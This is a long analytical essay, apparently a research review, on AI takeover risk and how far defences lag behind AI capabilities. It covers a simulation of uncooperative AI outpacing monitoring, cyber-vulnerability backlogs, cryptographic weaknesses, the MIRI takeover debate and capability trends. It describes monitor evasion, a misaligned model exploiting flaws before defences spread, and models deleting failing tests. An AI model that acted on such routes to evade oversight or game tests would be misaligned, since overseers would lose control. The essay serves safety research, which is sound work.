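F is the share of misbehaviour that developers have both detected and fixed, about 28% today on the central estimates. Developers detect M/(M + E) of misbehaviour, where M is the accumulated stock of monitoring methods and E is everything that makes misbehaviour hard to see. Cooperative AIs and people add to M, while uncooperative AIs add to E. Growth in automation also adds to E, because larger and stranger systems are harder to monitor even if none of them is hiding anything.

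Audits and monitoring by AI companies suggest a misbehaviour rate of about 2.5%. EleutherAI assumes that these methods catch half of all misbehaviour, so the uncooperative share starts at 5%. AI labour starts at a fifth of human labour. With these inputs, accidental leakage from people accounts for about three-quarters of new uncooperative work at first, but self-propagation becomes the main source as AI takes over the work. The uncooperative share passes 10% when AI labour is ten times human labour, about 1.4 years after the two are equal, and eventually settles near 25%.

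EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high risk, though it calls the exact line somewhat arbitrary. The simulation is less reliable beyond that point because it omits open conflict between the pools and any emergency shift of resources into safety. It also doesn't model AI seizing power in the wider world. A "takeover" in the simulation means uncooperative AI comes to do nearly all the work of building AI.

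To explore the uncertainty, EleutherAI drew random values for seven inputs, including the share of misbehaviour that developers detect today (30% to 90%) and in the long run (5% to 95%). The table lists the other five inputs and the fix rate, which EleutherAI held constant. For each, it gives the change that would, on its own, bring the central path below 10%.

| Input | Central value | Range | Change needed |
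|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI | 6.2% | 0.6% to 22% in most draws, up to 95% in the rest | Below about 3% |
| Self-propagation, relative to cooperative AI | 1 | 0.85 to 1.35 | Below 0.7 |
| Strength of evasion, relative to monitoring | 2 | 0.73 to 5.48 | About 3 times as much monitoring |
| Leakage from human labour | 6.2% | 4.5% to 8.5% | No change is enough |
| AI's skill at monitoring, relative to people | 1 | One-third to 3 | No change is enough |
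| Speed of fixing detected misbehaviour | Half in about 4 months | Constant | About 6 times as fast |

The human inputs make little difference in the long run because AI labour comes to far exceed human labour. Even extremely fast fixing only lowers the uncooperative share to about 8%, because developers cannot fix problems they have not noticed.

In 35% of the random draws, the uncooperative share ended below 10%. That figure depends heavily on the ranges chosen. About 37% of the draws have AI leakage below 3%, which is enough by itself to give the central path a good outcome, so a different range for that one input could have changed the result a lot. EleutherAI also assumes that all of today's misbehaviour reproduces itself, which it admits is not yet true. If only a tenth did, the uncooperative share would end at around 1.5%. However, sudden swings in leakage and self-propagation would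 lower the share of draws with good outcomes from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on the size and type of the swings.

In *can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, Johnston also reports that making self-propagation only 3–4% more effective tips the simulation's central path into full takeover. Johnston puts little weight on the simulation's outputs as predictions, which is sensible because the least certain inputs are also the ones that matter most. The simulation is more useful for identifying what to measure. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* recommends testing old models with new audits, which would show how much misbehaviour earlier audits had missed.

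Observed misbehaviour gives some warning of bad outcomes. Outcomes are good in 35% of all draws, but in 60% of those where observed misbehaviour is no higher than today when AI labour equals human labour, and in 29% of those where it is higher. When AI labour is five times human labour, the corresponding figures are 79% and 22%. But every good path has a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of it, so a clean record cannot prove that developers are on a good path.

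EleutherAI's simulation measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of in years, so the speed of takeoff has no effect on the final share. A faster takeoff runs through the same sequence sooner. This depends on monitoring, fixing and the replacement of old models all speeding up with automation, like the defences in the technology column of the earlier table. EleutherAI acknowledges that some of these steps might be limited to a human pace. In its central estimate, AI labour doubles every five months and developers fix half of the known misbehaviour in about four. If AI labour doubled twice as fast and fixing still took four months, developers would fix only half as much per doubling. In the simulation, a fix rate below the central value leads to full takeover.

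## Why danger may come early: defences that arrive late

EleutherAI's simulation goes badly when developers fix misbehaviour at a human pace while AI labour multiplies. The argument that danger will peak early relies on a similar bottleneck in the wider world. A new model can do harmful things from the day its training ends, before anyone has built a defence against them. Designing the defence takes time, and getting hospitals, utilities and ministries to install it usually takes longer. The hazard rate therefore starts high and falls as the defence spreads, as long as the threat doesn't grow in the meantime.

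Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a report on the programme's first weeks, makes this argument about hacking. Anthropic expects models like its own Claude Mythos Preview to make software far safer eventually, because developers will catch flaws before release. Until then, AI finds flaws much faster than people can patch them, and the company warns that this "interim period" brings new risks.

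In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall an earlier period when the internet's defences lagged behind attacks. Self-spreading worms were new, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders responded with better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, improved patching and rewards for people who report flaws. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unexpected inputs until something breaks, came later. They could find flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test.

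Both episodes fit the early-peak argument, since attackers gained an advantage or seemed about to, and defenders then adopted the new technology. But fuzzers probably improved slowly enough for defenders to adapt to each advance before the next. An early peak is much less certain when a stronger model arrives every few months.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

The longer a dangerous capability stays in few hands, the more time defenders have to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner examines this in cases of misuse, such as terrorists using AI to hack a power grid or make a biological weapon. She argues against trying to keep such capabilities from bad actors indefinitely, a strategy she thinks Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang state most clearly.

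Her objection rests on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the most advanced systems at any given time. These keep getting more expensive to train, so a government can track them by watching a few companies with enormous computing clusters. A fixed-capability target concerns a particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, and the cost of that ability falls quickly once someone has achieved it. Pilz and colleagues call this fall in cost the access effect. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

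Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could simply track large stocks of uranium and the main enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become both more intrusive and less effective. With AI, she writes, something that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

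She therefore proposes using the delay before a capability spreads. Her adaptation buffer is the limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Some of the preparation would use AI, for instance by building the newest models into defensive software before attackers have anything similar. But much of it would not. She suggests teaching infrastructure operators about the attacks they are likely to face, planning for economic recovery after a major cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. (She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.)

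Toner would lengthen the buffer at both ends. Limited controls, such as keeping a new model private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent, would delay the date when the capability becomes widely available. Better forecasting would let people clearly see the capability coming sooner. One way to forecast is an uplift trial, which tests how much a model helps people do something dangerous. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner took this as a sign that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

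A buffer does not guarantee that society will adapt in time. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. The buffer could also disappear overnight if someone discovered a technique that made models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also says her argument does not cover takeover. People have long experience of adapting to new tools in the hands of bad actors, but none of adapting to machines smarter than they are, so she is much less confident that adaptation would work.

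### How quickly will defenders adopt AI?

Even a short buffer may be enough if defenders move fast, but researchers disagree sharply about how fast organisations adopt AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. Productivity figures showed little benefit from electric power for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station opened, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers.

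They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Even in ordinary work, people used AI for little of their time. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

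AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that this evidence comes from the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals may have no good sepsis predictor, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week. The project considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important adopters. AI companies face little regulation and know their own products well, so the project sees no particular obstacle to their using each new model to build the next.

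Both sides could be right about different groups, which would be the worst combination for defence. The most aggressive adopters determine how soon dangerous AI exists, but society stays exposed to it until the slowest important ones have updated their defences. A doctor can start consulting ChatGPT in an afternoon, but replacing the hospital's old servers takes a budget, a supplier and a night when the wards can do without them.

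In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on slow adoption to protect society from misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational change. They rely instead on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They want schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses to have the AI-assisted security testing that technology companies already have, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology products. They think restricting models would gain a few months at most, and that governments trying to gain more time would need ever more intrusive powers. A single breakthrough that made training cheap could then leave an unprepared society exposed all at once.

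If institutions are as slow as they describe, strengthening defences quickly will be harder than it sounds. A hospital that needs years to adopt a useful new technology may not manage to do so within a few months, and they concede that the US government has a poor record on such work. The comparison is a little unfair. Installing a security update is much easier for an organisation than rebuilding its work around AI, so updates are the most favourable case for quick adaptation.

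### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Software security provided an unusually well-documented test of the early-peak argument in 2026. Anthropic began searching open-source software with an early version of Mythos Preview in February. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the company launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with about 50 organisations. Anthropic withheld the model from the public, saying that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants on 2 June. In Toner's terms, the restriction was meant to postpone the end of the buffer while defenders repaired the most important software.

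By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, and several partners were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported at least 129,000 verified flaws by October. Outside firms had confirmed only about 6,000 from Anthropic's search of open-source software by early November, so most of the 129,000 are presumably in the partners' own products, where outsiders cannot count the repairs.

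Repairs to open-source software can be roughly counted. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of fixes for 97, or 6%. By 2 November, the share had doubled to about one in eight, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix had risen from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three fixes a day. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

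In May, Anthropic could reasonably say that it was too early to judge. Under the industry's usual rules, a flaw stays secret for 90 days after discovery, and much of that time remained. That explanation no longer holds for the early reports. Even if all 629 fixes known by November were for flaws reported by 22 May, more than 60% of the flaws reported by that date would still have had no known fix over five months later. Some of the reports were wrong, and maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic acknowledged in May that the system was overloaded and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

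The serious flaws that maintainers did fix took two weeks on average. Most of the delay seems to come from waiting for someone to start on a fix, although the unfixed flaws may also be the harder ones. Organisations that own their code have much shorter queues. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers using Claude Security, a scanning tool that runs on a less capable public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

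The backlog is probably less dangerous than its size suggests. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. By November, VulnCheck, where Garrity works, had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. But Anthropic had kept about four-fifths of its findings secret, and attackers can hardly exploit flaws they don't know about. The low figure is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if attackers could find the rest themselves with a similar model.

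Repairs also protect software only against models that have already searched it. The 271 flaws found in Firefox 150 were more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Fixing every flaw the older model could find would still have left hundreds for the newer one. The danger from a given model may well peak early and then fall, but the total danger falls only if successive models find fewer flaws that matter.

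Sources even disagree about when the danger began. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models, and criticises Anthropic for asking the public to trust figures it won't explain. If he is right, attackers already had comparable tools in April and restricting Mythos Preview achieved little. Anthropic agrees that public models can find many flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. On that account, the danger began earlier for simple flaws than for sophisticated ones, and the restriction helped only with the latter.

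### When similar models reach everyone

A restricted release works only until someone else publishes a comparable model. The clearest example is an open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's parameters. Anyone can then download the model, run it and remove its safeguards, and no one can recall it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the number of days between each major open-weight model's release and the first date on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score on a general index of ability. The weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, its equal on that index. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when it appeared on 1 December. Several earlier flagships, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days,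 also fall within Raschka's rough range of two to six months.

Other estimates are mostly similar. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for as easily. None of these figures measures hacking specifically, so the delay for attackers could be longer or shorter. Raschka counts from public release and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Any period of restricted use, like the one for Mythos Preview, must therefore be added to his figures.

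If a maintainer starts on a fix at once and finishes in two weeks, and everyone installs it within about 63 days, the delay assumed in Landolt and colleagues' simulation, the repair takes about 77 days. That leaves six weeks to spare in a four-month buffer of about 120 days. But if the flaw first waits in a queue for a year, it will remain unfixed long after the buffer ends. More maintainers, or AI tools that write and test fixes reliably, could therefore help defence as much as several extra months of restricted access.

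Publishing a fix can help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, was given Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. The same method would be more useful against industrial machines, which get updates much later than browsers do.

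### A replacement that existed before the weakness was known

In cryptography, a defence against quantum computers came before the threat. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first post-quantum encryption standards in August 2024, to replace methods that a large quantum computer could break. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a different threat, from AI. While testing unreleased models in recent months, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected methods and withheld the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the NIST standards.

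Quantum-resistant encryption had already been invented, so nearly all of the defence lag comes from installing it. More than two years after NIST published the standards, organisations were still far from finishing the switch. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and that Google was aiming for 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI have now moved their completion dates from several years away to the first half of 2027. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, back a faster switch across the internet.

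Replacing cryptography is slow for practical reasons. The NSA (2026), the US agency responsible for securing military and intelligence networks, tells organisations to begin by listing where they use cryptography, which suggests that many don't know. Some devices use cryptography to check that their basic software is genuine, and updating that check may require replacing the hardware. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods, but existing machines may stay in use for years.

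Some of the damage may be irreversible. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. If the weaknesses make that possible, a defence installed in 2027 will protect only messages sent afterwards, and a diplomatic message intercepted in 2025 will still be readable.

The replacements may not stay secure forever either. Otto also reports that Anthropic, in a separate result, found a method that weakens the mathematics behind two of the NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The method doesn't break them in practice, but the company is now "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. American officials therefore want systems whose cryptography can be replaced easily. An organisation that builds such a system does most of the work once and can respond faster to later discoveries, which shortens its defence lag.

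The known dates differ in which step holds defenders up:

| Capability | First known | First defence | Available to outsiders | Defence in wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws with Mythos Preview | By February 2026 | February 2026 | In dispute | Not by November 2026 |
| General abilities of Claude Fable 5.1 | By 1 September 2026 | From 1 September 2026, for defenders who used it | 4 November 2026, as open weights | Unknown |
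| Exploiting the cryptographic weaknesses | 2026, exact date withheld | August 2024 | No known date | 2027 to 2030 in published plans |

In the two cases with evidence about wide use, the first defence was available immediately or well in advance, but installing it was slow. This supports the first half of the argument, that danger rises before defences spread. The later fall in danger is still a forecast, because neither defence is used widely enough yet to show how much safer it makes people.

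### From misuse to takeover

Toner's buffer ends when a capability becomes widely available, but a misaligned frontier model has its own capabilities without that delay. Let F be the date when people clearly foresee a capability, E the date when the first model has it and S the date when it has spread to outsiders. The time available for preparation is then

against criminals: S − F

against the frontier model itself: E − F.

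Suppose that people foresee a capability in January, the first model acquires it in July and open-weight models match it the following January. If defences take nine months to build, they will be ready in October, three months before criminals get the capability but three months after the frontier model could have acted. Restricting the model's release for another six months would delay only the spread to criminals, so it wouldn't protect against the model itself. Forecasting the capability three months earlier would help against both. Of Toner's two ways to lengthen the buffer, better forecasting therefore also helps against takeover, while delaying the spread mostly doesn't. Developers could also allow more time for defences against takeover by training the model later.

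Replacing the weak cryptographic methods could come in time to stop criminals but too late to stop a misaligned model. Criminals may not learn of the weaknesses before the replacement is in place. But the companies found them while testing unreleased models. If one of those models had been misaligned and able to exploit what it found, it could have done so while much of the internet still used the old methods. Nothing in the joint statement suggests that any model tried.

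Adaptation to misuse can still raise the takeover threshold. A patch that keeps out thieves also keeps out a hostile AI, unless the AI can find another way in. Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers use their leading models to build defences against weaker ones, but warn that attackers may still have a large advantage in biotechnology and some other fields. These defences would also remove some of the openings that the next frontier model might use. A wave of AI-assisted crime might even make a takeover harder by leading companies to pay for security repairs they had put off.

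The severity of cyber misuse in a given year is nevertheless a poor measure of how close AI is to the takeover threshold. Criminals usually want money, and their thousands of small attacks give defenders many failures to learn from. An AI seeking lasting control might gain more from one attempt of a kind nobody has seen before. It would also need more than stolen passwords, since people could still disconnect machines, use force or refuse to cooperate. Cyber misuse can still measure the defence lag on one possible route to takeover, and the 2026 record suggests that for open-source software this lag is often longer than five months.

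Toner's distinction also implies a later problem. At first, takeover is a frontier risk, because only the most capable model could be above the threshold. But if the threshold stopped rising, the capability needed for a takeover would be fixed, and the cost of reaching it would fall as it does for any other fixed level of capability. If only one company could build such a model in 2030, hundreds of developers might be able to build one a few years later, and some of them would be careless. A longer period of danger would then follow an early peak in takeover risk, even if frontier companies had learned to align their own models.

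## Why danger may return: capability jumps and fast takeoff

Danger could return after defences have caught up if training becomes cheaper. It could also return if progress at the frontier speeds up, which could happen much sooner. A threshold that has stayed ahead of AI for years may have been rising only just fast enough to do so.

In the earlier example of the lag condition, defenders used AI six months behind the frontier and could safely be up to nine months behind. Suppose a developer now trains a model with abilities that the trend would have produced seven months later. The defenders are now 13 months behind, four months over the limit, and a danger window opens. If progress continues at its usual pace from the new level, the window stays open for six months, until the defenders are using the new model too. If progress pauses while the trend catches up, the window closes after four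 months.

A lasting speed-up, like the doubled pace in the same example, is worse than a single jump because catching up once is not enough, and the defenders stay exposed until they shorten their lag.

Fast takeoff is the extreme case of a capability jump. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, measures takeoff by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, will fit into one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of science. On the fast view, AI that improves itself becomes vastly superhuman within months and soon afterwards produces technology that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI must also automate the physical side of its own production, so the transformation takes years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff. Defenders with a six-month lag would face weapons five years more advanced than their own if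 AI produced ten years of progress per calendar year, and a century more advanced if it produced 200.

### The dispute under "The Problem"

"The Problem", an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, warns that developing smarter-than-human AI this decade would end in an unprecedented catastrophe. It also claims that AI vastly outstrips every human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. In August 2025, commenters discussing the essay argued over how much time there would be between human-level and superhuman AI, and whether that time would help.

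Ryan Greenblatt objected that this was false of chess, Go, essay writing and programming, among other things. One of the essay's defenders accepted that the sentence was hyperbole. Go programs took about eight years to get from playing at all to playing far better than any human, and chess programs took about forty. The practical change can still be abrupt. If an employer needs photographs sorted with fewer than 10% errors, a program is useless to them until its error rate falls below 10%, at which point it may replace the human sorters.

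Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought that if AIs about as good as people at programming, research and computer security exist for several years before superintelligence, it will arrive in a world that is "crucially different from ours". What happens then would be harder to predict from today's conditions. People would already have had an obvious warning of how important AI is. They could use human-level AIs for alignment research, study them to learn when serious misalignment appears, and give them jobs they would not trust a superintelligence to do. Those AIs might be misaligned, but he thought people could probably control them.

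Only some of these advantages would raise the takeover threshold. Using human-level AI to guard against superintelligence would raise it, while better alignment research would make the superintelligence less likely to attempt a takeover. Both would reduce the risk, and Shlegeris judged that a three-year window makes takeover look three times less likely. He still put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%. The two estimates would be consistent if, for example, he thought such a window 80% likely and put the risk at 25% with it and 75% without it.

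MIRI's side doubted that people would use the window well. One respondent questioned whether three years with near-human AI would change the conclusion, and was pessimistic about scientific breakthroughs arriving just in time. Another, who had helped edit the essay, complained that people who hope to make the most of the window are too confident about its shape. In this respondent's view, their hopes each have some chance of success but are likely to fail together, so adding more does not help much. A participant on the other side gave about a 60% chance that AIs would not scheme against people until some time after surpassing top experts at nearly everything. With enough time at that level, people could hand alignment work over to the AIs. This participant gave the whole favourable sequence about a 35% chance.

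Shlegeris's main complaint was that the essay left out a step. He compared it to warning that an invader will land on America's east coast when the invader might equally land on the west coast. The advice to enlarge the army may be the same either way, but readers cannot properly assess the warning if they are told about only one of the possible landings.

#### Yudkowsky's dragon

Yudkowsky denied that gradual progress removes the central difficulty. He imagined someone raising a dragon inside a city. However much the owner learns while the dragon is small, those lessons have to hold the first time it is strong enough to defeat the army and burn the city down. Whether dragons mature in a day or a decade, and even if there are a hundred of them with confident owners, at some point the owners can no longer survive a mistake.

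He then gave a rough numerical example in which two dozen things change as AI becomes able to kill the people studying it. Researchers see early signs of twelve and deliberately produce six more in advance, but the last six surprise them. A third of their safety measures fail, and everyone dies. He added that real companies are nowhere near this careful. AI models were already deleting tests that their code failed instead of fixing the code, and nobody had halted development because of it.

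Shlegeris agreed that no plan could avoid all the risk. But Yudkowsky claimed that the lessons would probably fail to carry over, and the comparison did not establish that, because a machine built in America usually works in Australia too.

In his main answer, he distinguished the level of capability at which AIs start plotting against people from the level at which they could win. He saw no strong reason for the two to be close together. If plotting starts well below the level needed to win, researchers can study it in AIs too weak to do much harm and find out which remedies work. If it starts well above that level, people will have help from AIs that are more capable than humans and are not plotting. He called these arguments plausible but not very robust. He also saw no reason to expect two dozen things to change together, since machine learning does not normally produce many massive discontinuities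 at once.

Another commenter pointed out that losing a third of the safety measures need not be fatal if any one of them is enough, for example if a single working monitor gets a dangerous AI switched off. With six independent measures, each with a two-thirds chance of working, the chance of survival is about 9% if all six must work and over 99% if only one must. Real measures would be somewhere in between, and they would hardly be independent if the same people designed them for the same models.

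Shlegeris is right that a first test can have fatal stakes without being one that people will probably fail. Raising the takeover threshold means that an AI must be more capable before it can take over. Developers can therefore learn from more capable systems before they face that test, though they could still fail it.

But his confidence depends on AI improving in small steps. If researchers had repeatedly improved their methods against this kind of cheating while AI advanced slowly, he thought the methods would be pretty likely to work for one more tenfold increase in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If AI jumped several such steps at once, researchers would be relying on lessons from a much weaker system.

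### What six months of lag costs at the present pace

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (March 2025) found that it was doubling about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, now estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

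If a defender's AI is L months behind the frontier and the doubling time is d months, the frontier model's time horizon exceeds the defender's by a factor of

2^(L/d).

With a six-month lag, that is 2^(6/7), or about 1.8, at the older pace and 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, at the newer one.

| Defence lag | Ratio if horizons double every 7 months | Ratio if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
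| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |
| 24 months | 11 | 100 |

To keep the same ratio at the new pace, defenders who were six months behind would have to cut their lag to about three months. The gap grows most for the slowest defenders. A utility that still takes two years to adopt a model now faces a hundredfold gap, up from elevenfold.

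The doubling time seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with allowances for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% change in either direction would put the six-month ratio between 2.9 and 3.6. Individual horizons are much less certain, since one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But an error that affected every model equally would cancel out of the ratio.

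A frontier model with 3.2 times the defender's time horizon might have a small advantage or a large one, depending on how long the two horizons are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

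Above all, the time horizon does not measure the ability to take over. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are self-contained with clear success criteria. AI does worse on messier work, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A takeover attempt would be extremely messy, with opponents who adapt while the AI is working, and no one has measured how fast AI is improving at this kind of work.

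AI may also be improving more slowly at real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's results with figures from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If this kind of gap were constant, AI would be less capable than the charts suggest at any given date, but the ratio between attacker and defender would be unchanged. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, which is more important for defenders. If that is typical, a six-month lag matters less than the table implies.

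Epoch AI likewise found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools, but a year of earlier data was too little to rule out acceleration. Recent training has not focused on that kind of task, which may explain the difference.

### Jumps in hacking ability

A trend line also hides differences between individual models. In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, to see whether Anthropic had exaggerated the model's hacking skills. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of benchmarks and had been released without causing a catastrophe.

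The review found a real jump in exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and well ahead of GPT-5.5. It was unclear whether the model was also much better at finding flaws, because Glasswing had brought a surge in spending on the search. If defenders lag by six months and can tolerate a lag of nine, a seven-month jump would open a danger window, provided exploitation were the skill that limited attackers. The jump would matter much less if attackers mainly lacked flaws to exploit.

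*Claude Mythos #3* argues that the model did not break the general trend, given its size and the time that had passed. On this view, the real change was that developers could make models larger again. The article still concludes that AI had crossed a threshold in cybersecurity. These judgements are compatible because steady progress also crosses thresholds at particular times.

A sharper change appeared in December. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, the hardest of the institute's simulated company networks, in every completed run without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. In April, the institute had reported the first success by any model on a much easier simulation, a small and weakly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no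 deliberately planted way in.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

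An AI can go from always failing at a task to always succeeding without an equally large jump in skill. If an attack has 20 necessary steps and an AI completes each with 85% reliability, the whole attack succeeds 4% of the time. At 98% reliability per step, it succeeds 67% of the time. A takeover attempt would probably have many necessary steps too, so its chance of success could rise from negligible to high over a few model generations while each skill improved smoothly. Forecasters who wait for an obvious jump in skill could miss this rise.

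### Progress that outsiders cannot see

Kinniment and colleagues evaluate public models, but developers also have unreleased ones, such as those that found the recent weaknesses in cryptography. A company's models may improve smoothly in private but seem to jump in capability when it releases one. For defenders who use only public models, the time a model spends unreleased adds to their lag. If they take six months to adopt a model that was unreleased for six months, they are twelve months behind instead of six. At the present doubling time, this raises the ratio of the newest model's horizon to that of the defenders' model from about 3 to about 10.

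The developers' own research could also produce jumps, because AI now helps design its successors and a better successor helps more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and it observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

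Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published report. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. It says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

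Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research work it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Capability depends on both computing power and algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and experiments, which also need computing power. If the two matter equally, the work must increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Because researchers use up the easiest ideas sooner at this pace, Cotra guesses that the increase must by now be about tenfold, as if each researcher did ten days' work in a day.

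Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about twelve. This agreement is only modest support for Cotra's estimate, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and her calculation uses a very simple model. But the calculation shows that a doubling of overall progress may hide a much larger change in how research gets done.

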